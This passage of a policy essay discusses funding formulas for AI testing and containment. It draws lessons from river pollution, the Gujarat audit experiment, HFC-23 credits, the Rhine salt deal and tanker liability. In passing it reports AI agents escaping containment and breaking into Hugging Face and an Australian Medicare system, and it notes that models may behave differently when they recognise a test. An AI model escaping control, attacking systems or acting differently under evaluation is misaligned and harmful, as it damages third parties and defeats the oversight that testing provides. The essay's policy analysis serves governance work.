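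Dividing the work lets a small member contribute something other than money. Kenya can't match Britain's budget, but Kenyan testers can judge a model's answers in Swahili much better than British ones can. A formula that counted only cash would leave out this contribution.

The exercises were practice in testing, meant to help participants agree on methods rather than to check whether a particular model was safe to release, so a downloadable model was good enough. The US belongs to the network, but UK AISI does not list it among the nine participants in the third exercise. A group without the US may agree on methods more easily, but it will struggle to get unreleased models from American companies.

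### Paying for research and paying for tests

Much of the money that governments and companies have pooled so far is for research. When the network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, governments and private funders announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content. About a third was to come from USAID, the American aid agency. The Trump administration dismantled USAID the following year, so that part may never have reached researchers.

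A larger example is the Alignment Project, which UK AISI started in July 2025 to give grants for alignment research. It began with about £15 million from a group that included the British and Canadian governments, charities, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when the total reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Some of the support is computing time instead of cash.

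This mix of payers is reasonable for research. Governments contribute because everyone can use published results, and companies contribute because they need the results for their products. A company could try to steer the grants away from inconvenient subjects, but it doesn't decide whether a paper on monitoring agents, for example, is enough to clear its next model for release.

Funding tests of a particular system raises different problems from funding research. The results may be out of date within months, when the developer changes the model. They help one company sell one product, but they can also delay its release. The tester needs access to that model, possibly with its safeguards off, while a researcher can often work on a public one. So an AI company's gift to the Alignment Project is no substitute for paying to test its own systems. Governments that report spending on "AI safety"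 should also list research and testing separately, because nobody can tell from a figure of £27 million for research grants whether a tester will have enough time with a model due next month.

### A fund that chooses the testers

Developers could instead pay for tests of their own systems through a common fund. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes an AI Assessment Fund, to which each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies spending between $19 billion and $100 billion, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million each, about what large American companies pay their financial auditors. Charities could also contribute to the fund.

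The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so a company couldn't reward a lenient one with more work. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and overlooked signs of fraud. Under their plan, an independent non-profit would run the fund, and assessors would rotate between companies and have a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to be guaranteed sufficient access, but the fund would be voluntary, so a company could still shorten its tests or leave.

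Companies have set up such a body themselves before. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the TÜV inspection system. AI developers have less reason to do the same, because they would be paying partly to protect strangers, while the boiler owners were protecting their own workers and buildings.

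Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the charge. A developer that rents its computing from a cloud company may own few data centres and so owe little, even if it ran the most dangerous models. Counting what developers spend on rented computing would fix this. But like the EU's supervisory fee, a flat percentage would not reward better containment.

States at risk could also contribute to such a fund. The companies might pay for a standard set of tests on every model, and a group of governments might pay for extra tests covering their own languages and infrastructure. The subsidy would stay small, and the governments would get assessors they helped to choose without each having to build its own institute.

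Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, propose a consortium of developers and outside evaluators. It would coordinate risk evaluations rather than just pay for them, and produce standards based on the results. They propose it because there are few independent evaluators, who put too much effort into some risks and too little into others and have trouble sharing what they know.

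One argument for a consortium is that it reduces the number of relationships. If 5 developers, 10 evaluators and 10 regulators all deal with every member of the other two groups, there are 200 relationships, each with its own terms on secrecy and access. If they all deal with a consortium instead, there are 25. But whoever runs the consortium then has a great deal of power, and developers that belong to it may use their membership to weaken the standards. Gruetzemacher and colleagues leave raising the money until after they have a final proposal, so their plan would still need something like the AI Assessment Fund, or a formula for dividing the bill among states.

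### Dividing the bill among states

A contribution key is a formula for dividing a common budget. Suppose Canada, Singapore and Chile agree to spend $100 million on preventing harm from AI tests. They would spend $60 million in Canada, where the developer works, to secure its models and test environments, $30 million in Singapore to monitor the servers hosted there, and $10 million in Chile, a state at risk, to protect its hospitals. The table shows how much each country would pay, in millions of dollars, under six keys.

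| Key | Canada (developer) | Singapore (host) | Chile (at risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| National income | 71 | 18 | 11 |
| Expected harm | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| Origin | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Local responsibility | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Equal sharing with everyone upstream | 78.3 | 18.3 | 3.3 |

Equal shares are simple and might work for a small secretariat. But if the budget is large, equal shares would require Chile to pay three times what its own protection costs.

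The income key uses rough figures for the size of the three economies: $2.2 trillion, $550 billion and $350 billion. Governments are familiar with this method because the United Nations sets its members' dues mostly by national income, with discounts for poorer countries and a ceiling of 22% for any one member. The method does not account for who causes the danger. It favors Chile in this example only because Canada has both the larger economy and the developer. If a small rich country hosted the developer and a large one was at risk, the large one would pay most of the bill.

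Under the expected-harm key, countries pay in proportion to what they stand to lose. The table assumes that 70% of the harm would occur in Chile. Charging Chile the most has some logic, since it gains the most from prevention, but this is the harshest form of the victim-pays rule. A country would owe more if its hospitals used old, insecure computers. Governments would also have a reason to play down the danger they faced, and nobody has reliable estimates to contradict them.

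Under the origin key, the developer's country pays for everything. This is closest to the default in the International Law Commission's articles. But Canada would then want a small budget because it would be paying, and Singapore could face a dispute over whether hosting the servers made it a state of origin too.

The last two keys come from research on rivers. Debing Ni and Yuntong Wang's *Sharing a Polluted River* (2007) considers a river that flows through several territories, each with a known cost of cleaning its own stretch. Under local responsibility, each territory pays that cost itself. This corresponds to an old legal doctrine that a state is sovereign over whatever happens in its territory. Ni and Wang show that the rule follows if the shares must add up to the total cost, separate bills give the same result as one combined bill, and a territory with nothing to clean pays nothing.

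Under the other rule, a territory shares the cost of its stretch equally with everyone upstream, since any of them may have polluted it. In the AI example, Canada is furthest upstream, followed by Singapore and then Chile. Canada pays all of its own $60 million. Canada and Singapore split Singapore's $30 million, at $15 million each. All three countries split Chile's $10 million, at about $3.3 million each. In total, Canada pays about $78.3 million and Singapore pays about $18.3 million.

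The same numbers follow from the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing costs in game theory. The calculation assumes that any group of countries is responsible for every stretch from its furthest-upstream member down. Canada alone would then owe $100 million, Singapore alone $40 million and Chile alone $10 million. If the countries join a group one at a time, each pays the average amount it adds to the group's bill across all possible joining orders. Chile adds $10 million in the two of six orders where it joins first. It adds nothing in the other four, because a country upstream is already responsible for its stretch, so its average is $3.3 million.

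Upstream sharing looks fairer to Chile, but it can encourage the wrong spending. An extra dollar of protection in Chile costs Chile only 33 cents, while an extra dollar of containment in Canada costs Canada the full dollar. If each government sets its own part of the budget, Chile will ask for too much and Canada will offer too little, even though containment at the source may protect far more people. The three countries would have to agree on the budget before applying the key.

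AI also differs from a river in ways that affect the result. Water flows downhill, so nobody disputes which states are upstream. An escaped agent can go anywhere, including back into Canada, and Singapore may host a test one month and suffer from another state's test the next. States at risk also have no natural order. If Peru joined Chile at the bottom of the list, whichever came first would have to help pay for the other, though neither had harmed the other. States could treat all those at risk as equals at the bottom of the list, but that would be a new rule.

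The costs are also less certain. Ni and Wang assume that everyone knows what each stretch of the river costs to clean, but a developer can claim ordinary computing as containment. Equal sharing also takes no account of how much each upstream territory contributed to the problem, so Singapore pays as much towards Chile's protection as Canada does, even if Singapore only rented out some servers. Governments could weight the shares by responsibility, but they would then have to agree on what each one was responsible for, and the formula was meant to avoid that dispute.

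Different parts of the budget need different formulas for sharing costs. It is sensible to divide the cost of research that every country can use according to members' income, and the cost of testing and containing a particular developer's systems according to where those systems come from. The wealthier members could also help Chile protect its hospitals, which it will have to defend against criminals in any case.

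### Influenza and Chernobyl

Companies already pay into a common international budget to prepare for influenza pandemics. Laboratories send virus samples to an international network that the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates, and manufacturers use the samples to make vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing its samples of a dangerous bird flu, because companies abroad could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. After four years of negotiation, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011.

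Under the framework, manufacturers of influenza vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests that use the network pay half of its running costs. WHO put these costs at $56.5 million for 2010, so the companies' half is about $28 million a year. They divide it by a formula based mainly on their sales of influenza products. WHO spends the money on preparing for and responding to pandemics, much of it in countries with weak laboratories. Companies that receive certain samples also sign contracts promising, for example, to set aside some of their vaccine for WHO in a pandemic.

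The influenza arrangement is a useful model for the AI Assessment Fund because rival companies pay by a known formula and a public body decides how to use the money. But the manufacturers don't cause influenza, and they pay because they benefit from the network. The bargaining positions are also reversed. Companies needed the virus samples that governments held, so Indonesia could force a negotiation by withholding them, whereas in AI the companies hold the models and governments need access. The closest equivalent a state at risk can withhold is access to its market, so the proposal for middle powers to open their markets only to companies that accept tests may matter more than any offer of money. An AI fund would also need a formula that rises with the cost of tests, because a sum based on one year's costs would soon be too small.

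Foreign governments paid to contain the hazard at Chernobyl. Soviet workers had hurriedly built a concrete and steel shelter over the destroyed reactor, and by the 1990s it was deteriorating. Ukraine, newly independent and poor, couldn't afford to replace it. In 1995 Ukraine agreed with the G7 countries and the European Commission to close the whole power station by 2000, and in 1997 the G7 and other donors set up the Chernobyl Shelter Fund. Eventually 45 donors contributed, most of them governments. The main result was a steel arch costing about €1.5 billion, which engineers slid over the reactor in 2016.

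The donors paid into a fund instead of giving the money directly to Ukraine. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development managed the fund, an assembly of donors supervised it, and payments followed the project's progress. This arrangement avoids most of the problems with a lump sum. Ukraine also contributed, and it shut the last working reactor at Chernobyl in December 2000.

The case for paying was unusually strong. The accident had already happened, so the money couldn't tempt anyone to create the hazard. The Soviet Union, which had built and run the reactor, no longer existed. Other countries faced a continuing danger from radioactive dust if the old shelter collapsed. It was also easy to verify that the arch had been built. A rich AI developer that wants help with its network controls meets none of these conditions. The closest AI equivalent might be a bankrupt developer that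 has left dangerous model weights on poorly guarded servers in a country that can't secure them.

In February 2025, a drone tore a hole in the finished arch over Chernobyl's destroyed reactor, and Ukraine again needed foreign help to repair the arch. Containing AI systems would require steady funding from the start because every generation of models would need new staff and tests. A fund that depended on occasional pledges would therefore be a poor way to pay for containment.

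## Evidence from pollution control, auditing and shipping

No study appears to have measured how a rule about cross-border costs changes what AI developers spend on testing and containment. No government is known to have billed a foreign developer for prevention, and developers rarely publish what they spend on it, so there has been little to measure. Even the finding by Laufer and colleagues that weak regulation can backfire comes from a mathematical model, not company data.

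Researchers have better data on older hazards than on AI. They have studied whether governments tolerate more pollution when it flows abroad, whether auditors are more honest when the company they audit doesn't pay them, and what happened when other people paid polluters to stop. None of these industries is much like AI, so each result applies to AI only under certain conditions.

### Rivers that cross borders

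In theory, a government that considers only its own residents will spend too little on preventing harm abroad. Rivers are a good place to test this because water flows one way, so it is clear who is upstream.

Sigman's *International Spillovers And Water Quality In Rivers* (2001) used United Nations monitoring data to compare pollution in international and domestic rivers. She found that free riding may substantially increase pollution in international rivers, but her estimates depended on whether she adjusted for "country effects", the differences between countries that have nothing to do with borders. Without that adjustment, a country whose rivers are all dirty can look like a free rider. But the adjustment can also hide real free riding, because a government that sets one lax standard for the whole country will have equally dirty domestic and international rivers.

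The records are a further weakness. Sigman (2002), in *Trade and Pollution in Shared Resources*, points out that an upstream country has a reason to selectively report its cleaner readings, and a downstream country its dirtier ones. European countries were also much more likely to take part. Beck, Bernauer and Kalbhenn (2009) studied a European monitoring network from 1965 to 2005 and found that governments reported more data where a river ran from one country into another, and that EU members reported less than other countries, other things being equal.

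Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017), in *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, avoided most of these problems by studying rivers in Brazil, which often redraws its county borders. The number of counties rose from 3,991 in 1980 to 5,507 in 2000. A monitoring station once in the middle of a county could end up close to where the river left the county, so Lipscomb and Mobarak could compare the same place before and after the border moved. They used 5,989 measurements from 372 pairs of stations.

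River pollution rose by 1.5% to 3% with each kilometre closer to the border where the river left the county, or by 16% to 34% over ten kilometres. Each extra border between two stations raised pollution by 3%. Satellite images of lights at night suggest that counties let more people settle near the river in their downstream parts, where sewage would soon flow into another county. Counties do not split at random, but Lipscomb and Mobarak found no sign of the same pattern in the years before a split.

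These counties pushed pollution onto their neighbours even though they were in the same state and under the same national laws. Separate countries face even fewer constraints, so governments will probably take AI risks to foreigners less seriously than risks to their own residents. For example, a government might fund tests of whether a model's safeguards work in its own language but neglect languages spoken elsewhere.

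The size of the effect doesn't carry over to AI, though. Sewage that leaves a county never comes back, whereas an escaped agent can easily attack a target in its developer's own country, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. A developer's government therefore has more reason to care about containment than an upstream county has to care about sewage. Pollution is also much easier to measure. The Brazilian study depended on instruments at fixed points on the river, and no comparable instrument measures the risk that one country's AI tests impose on another.

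Cooperation seems to reduce free riding. Lipscomb and Mobarak found larger border effects where it was harder for counties to negotiate. In *Damming the Commons*, a study of major dams around the world, Olmstead and Sigman (2015) found more dams in places some distance upstream of a foreign country. They also found some evidence that water treaties and finance from several countries make this less common.

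Ordinary trade helps less. Sigman expected countries that trade a lot to have more ways of rewarding or punishing each other over a shared river. Outside the European Union, her estimates imply that doubling trade between two countries is associated with about 10% less pollution at stations downstream of the border. But she found no clear effect at upstream stations, where a government would have to do the cleaning up, and she called the overall effect small and not especially robust. On this evidence, Australia's close trading relationship with the United States would not be enough to make the United States pay for containment on Australia's behalf.

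### Who hires the auditor

Developers now choose and often support the outsiders who test their models. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential must have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory used to hire and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers randomly chose about half of 473 factories and worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for them.

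They made four changes for those factories:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool, about $900 per audit. Factories under the old system paid around $480, which was too little to cover the cost of taking all the samples.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
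- In the second year, they paid the more accurate auditors more.

Near the end of the second year, engineers also repeated readings at a sample of the factories under the old system, so Duflo and colleagues could compare auditors' honesty under both systems. The table shows the share of smoke particle readings that were just within the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

| System | Auditors' readings just inside the limit | Engineers' readings just inside the limit |
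|---|---|---|
| Factory hires the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Random assignment and central payment | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met this limit, while the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Many auditors had evidently made up their numbers. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a factory was within the law. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%.

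Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at factories that couldn't choose their auditor than at factories that could. The improvement therefore did not come from hiring more honest people.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than at those under the old one. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system also account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

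The dirtiest factories had good reason to react most. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a factory's electricity made up over 70% of the regulator's responses when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% when a factory was only slightly over.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Auditors' reports became noticeably less favourable to factories when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have done much, since an auditor whom nobody checks can take the money without reporting more accurately. They estimated very tentatively that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300. The experiment ran for only two years, and auditors and engineers might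 have begun to collude if it had lasted longer.

This is encouraging for the proposed AI Assessment Fund, which would also choose and pay the assessors. But the fund would need the other parts of the Gujarat reform too, especially the repeat checks. If a full evaluation of a model costs $5 million, repeating one in five evaluations would add an average of $1 million per model. A large developer could afford that, and it would probably cost less than relying on unchecked reports.

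It would be harder to tell which AI report was accurate. In Gujarat, two teams could take the same sample at the same pipe and compare the results with a legal limit. Two teams testing an AI model can reach different conclusions because one allowed the model more attempts, as Epoch AI's mathematics results showed, and there is no agreed limit on a model's hacking ability. A fund could start by repeating tests with fixed settings on a stored copy of the model, and pay bonuses only for those tests. Even then, a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, just as the factories, which knew when the auditor was coming, could turn on their pollution controls for the day.

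AI also has few competent testers. The Gujarat experiment used 42 audit firms in its first year, so no factory could easily influence all of them. If a fund has only three or four qualified testers to assign, each will deal with the same developers repeatedly and may hope to work for them later.

More fundamentally, the Gujarat regulator could shut a factory down, whereas UK AISI can't stop a release. Accurate reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because a bad report could lead to penalties as severe as closure. A better way of choosing and paying testers might give Britain more honest reports about American models without making the models any safer. The case for copying Gujarat is therefore strongest in a country that can license developers' tests or refuse developers access to its market.

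### Credits for destroying a waste gas

There is also evidence that paying to prevent a hazard can increase it. HFC-23 is a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22, and a tonne of it traps as much heat as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, part of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, factories in developing countries could earn credits for destroying the gas and sell them to buyers in richer countries.

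According to River Resource Hub's *Kyoto's Carbon Offsetting Moves from Tragedy to Farce*, a campaigning article, buyers would pay around $140,000 for the destruction of a tonne of HFC-23. This was 70 times what it cost to burn the gas, which implies a cost of about $2,000 a tonne. The rules gave credits for destroying up to three tonnes of HFC-23 per 100 tonnes of refrigerant produced, so a factory could earn up to about $4,200 in credits for every tonne of refrigerant, on top of its sale price.

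The mechanism's rules allowed only existing factories to take part, and limited the waste rate and the amount of refrigerant that counted. Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, describes these as basic safeguards, aimed mainly at realistically estimating what each factory would have emitted without the credits. Researchers had doubted since at least 2007 that all of the reductions were genuine.

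Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found from the factories' own records that they produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. EIA (2010), an environmental campaign group, reported that several factories made exactly as much refrigerant each year as was eligible for credits, after making smaller or more variable amounts before the credits began. The World Bank, which had invested in the credits, defended the rules at the time.

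A similar scheme in Russia had the same result. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (2015) found that every Russian project to cut emissions of HFC-23 or SF6, another industrial gas with a very strong warming effect, increased its production of waste gas.

Schneider proposed basing credits on an ambitious benchmark for all factories instead of each factory's own past emissions. In 2011 the mechanism's board cut the maximum waste rate from 3% to 1%, which at the earlier prices would have reduced the payment from $4,200 to $1,400 per tonne of refrigerant. The European Union, the largest market, stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its emissions trading system in 2013.

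The scheme may have been less harmful to the climate than this suggests. Factories also destroyed some gas for which they received no credits, and by one later estimate this nearly made up for the excess credits. But the two errors would have nearly cancelled out only by luck, and factories were still found to produce more waste when they were paid more to destroy it.

States would have the same problem if they paid an AI developer for every escape attempt that its containment blocked, because the developer could earn more by provoking attempts.

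The consequences could be worse than with HFC-23. The factories burned most of the extra gas, so the main damage was that the credits let buyers emit more carbon dioxide than they should have. Containment is less reliable than an incinerator. If one escape attempt in 10,000 succeeds, a developer that provokes 100,000 extra attempts would cause ten more escapes on average.

Paying a developer for prevention is much safer when the developer can't affect the size of the hazard, or when the payment depends on a benchmark the developer doesn't control. For AI, the benchmark might be the measures that the most careful laboratories already take. A fund could pay a poor university to meet that standard, without paying it for each attack it stops. The payment should also stay close to the actual cost. A factory that received $2,100 for a job costing $2,000 would have had little reason to make more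 waste.

### The Rhine salt agreement

The Rhine is a rare case in which several states shared the cost of preventing pollution at its source in one of them. Potash mines in Alsace, owned by the French state, dumped large amounts of waste salt into the river. The salt harmed Dutch market gardeners, who watered their plants from the Rhine, and drinking water companies. Dutch governments complained for decades, and according to Dieperink (2010), the dispute was on the international agenda for more than 70 years.

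In 1976 the states along the river signed an agreement in Bonn under which France would reduce in stages the mines' discharge by 60 kilograms of chloride per second. They divided the cost of the first stage, an estimated 132 million French francs, as follows.

| State | Share of the cost | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 34% | Downstream, the main victim |
| France | 30% | Source of the mines' salt |
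| Germany | 30% | In between, with salt discharges of its own |
| Switzerland | 6% | Upstream |

The main victim therefore paid slightly more than the state that owned the mines, and the other states together covered 70% of the cost. This arrangement got France to agree, though few people would call it fair.

But money was not enough to get the work done. France planned to pump the salt deep underground, and people in Alsace feared that it would get into their drinking water. In 1979 the French government withdrew the agreement from parliament, and the Netherlands recalled its ambassador in protest. The agreement came into force only in 1985. From 1987 the mines stored some of their salt on land, which achieved the first-stage reduction of 20 kilograms per second.

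The states never carried out the rest of the original plan. In 1991 they agreed that France would store extra salt only when the chloride level at the German-Dutch border exceeded 200 milligrams per litre, and they paid for this in advance. France had to store less than they expected, which led to a dispute over the final accounts. A tribunal settled it in 2004. By then the mines had closed, and the closures had done more than the agreement to end their discharges.

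It is hard to say how much the payments achieved. They probably led to the first reduction, since France had resisted paying for it alone. But the gardeners were also suing the mines. In 1976 the European Court of Justice ruled that they could bring their claim in the Netherlands, where the damage occurred, and they eventually won. The threat of more claims may have made storage look cheaper to France.

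Conditions on the Rhine were unusually good for a deal of this kind. Only a few states were involved, and they had to deal with one another on many other matters. One of the governments that signed the agreement owned the mines. Anyone could measure the salt at the border, and the mines could not move. The first real reduction still came more than ten years after the signing.

An AI model may be obsolete within a year, so states don't have time to negotiate a separate agreement over each one. A standing fund with agreed shares would avoid that delay, but a state could still promise other governments prevention and then fail to get its own voters, or a private company, to accept it, as happened to the French government. Contributors should therefore pay in stages, as the Chernobyl donors did. For example, one payment could be due after an inspector confirms that a test network has no route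 to the internet.

### Tanker spills after 1990

Liability is supposed to make companies more careful without anyone having to supervise them. The United States greatly increased liability for oil spills after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 raised the limit on a large tanker owner's liability under federal law from $150 to $1,200 per gross ton, a measure of the ship's size. For a ship of 100,000 gross tons, the limit rose from $15 million to $120 million. The limit did not apply if the owner had been grossly negligent or had broken federal safety rules, and states could impose stricter liability of their own.

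The same law required new tankers to have double hulls, so that a hole in the outer hull would not necessarily let the oil out. Owners had to retire older single-hulled ships in stages between 1995 and 2015. Since both changes came from one law, a simple comparison of spills before and after 1990 can't separate their effects.

The timing helps separate the effects of liability and double hulls, because the new liability applied immediately while double hulls were introduced slowly. A US National Research Council committee that reviewed the law in *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) found that spills in American waters had fallen considerably in the early 1990s, when most tankers still had single hulls. The committee thought that owners had become more aware of what a spill could cost them and took more care to avoid accidents. But it also credited stricter inspections by ports, by the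 societies that certify ships and by the oil companies that hire them.

*The Effectiveness of Double Hulls in Reducing Vessel-Accident Oil Spillage* (Yip, Talley and Jin, 2011) used US accident records from 2001 to 2008 and found that double hulls reduced the size of spills by an average of 62% in tanker accidents and 20% in barge accidents. The study compared spill sizes after accidents had happened, so it doesn't show whether liability made accidents rarer.

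Nobody seems to have convincingly isolated the effect of liability. Tankers were becoming safer worldwide, including where American law did not apply. According to ITOPF, an organisation set up by tanker owners to deal with spills, the number of large spills fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about 9 in the 1980s, before the Act, then to about 8 in the 1990s and 3 in the 2000s. Higher liability probably contributed to the early improvement in American waters, by an unknown amount.

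Some owners responded by avoiding American ports. In 1990 Shell announced that it would stop sending its own tankers to most of them. Any liability rule can drive out a rich company and make room for a poorer one with less to lose. The Act dealt with this risk by requiring owners to prove, before they entered American waters, that they could pay up to the limit. The traditional shipping insurers refused to provide these guarantees, so specialist companies provided them instead.

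Oil and gas wells in Texas provide stronger evidence that such a requirement matters. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a rule that made it harder for well owners to escape their liabilities through bankruptcy. Small companies' environmental records improved substantially. They also produced less, and most of the production they gave up moved to larger companies with better records. This is roughly what the theory of judgment-proof companies predicts. For AI, the finding suggests that small testing companies with weak finances should have to show insurance or a guarantee before they handle a dangerous model, and that some of them would give up the work.

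Liability for oil spills is also easier to enforce than liability for AI would be. An oil slick is visible, and investigators can usually trace it to a ship. The ship has to enter the country's ports to do business there, so the government can check its insurance first. AI agents don't pass through a similar checkpoint, and Australia learned of the Medicare breach only from OpenAI's email. Liability for AI would therefore require a duty to keep records and report incidents.

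Unlike liability, a double hull works even if the owner is bankrupt or no one can prove fault, and an inspector can see whether a ship has one. The nearest equivalent in AI is a test network with no connection to the internet. But a double hull remains useful for decades, whereas testers would have to check their network again every time they changed it or tested a more capable agent.

### The developers' pauses in 2026

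No foreign government had charged OpenAI or Anthropic for prevention before the companies paused training and evaluation. The pauses therefore can't show how much a charge would change the way developers respond when their systems harm people abroad.

This is especially clear for OpenAI's August pause. OpenAI announced it about three weeks before telling Australia about the Medicare breach, so the Australian government could hardly have pressured the company. The obvious reason for the pause was the attack on Hugging Face. By the time of the September pause, Australia's prime minister had announced the breach, but OpenAI was also dealing with reports about US government websites and with failures in its own controls.

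The pauses do show that a developer can stop a large part of its work at short notice. If a state at risk asks for a dangerous test to stop while governments discuss it, the developer can't plausibly say that this is impossible. The pauses also show that, unlike the developer in the earlier invented example, a developer may spend heavily on prevention without any foreign charge.

But the companies acted after harm had occurred, and the most serious known harm was to another American company. This doesn't show whether they would have paused if all the victims had been in Chile.

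A real test would need a charge that applied to only some developers from a known date. Researchers would also need records from before that date, such as each developer's spending on containment and the number of high-risk tests it ran with live internet access. They could then check whether the developers that had to pay changed their behaviour more than the rest, much as the Brazilian study compared the same stretch of river before and after a border moved. Governments planning a charge could start collecting those records now.
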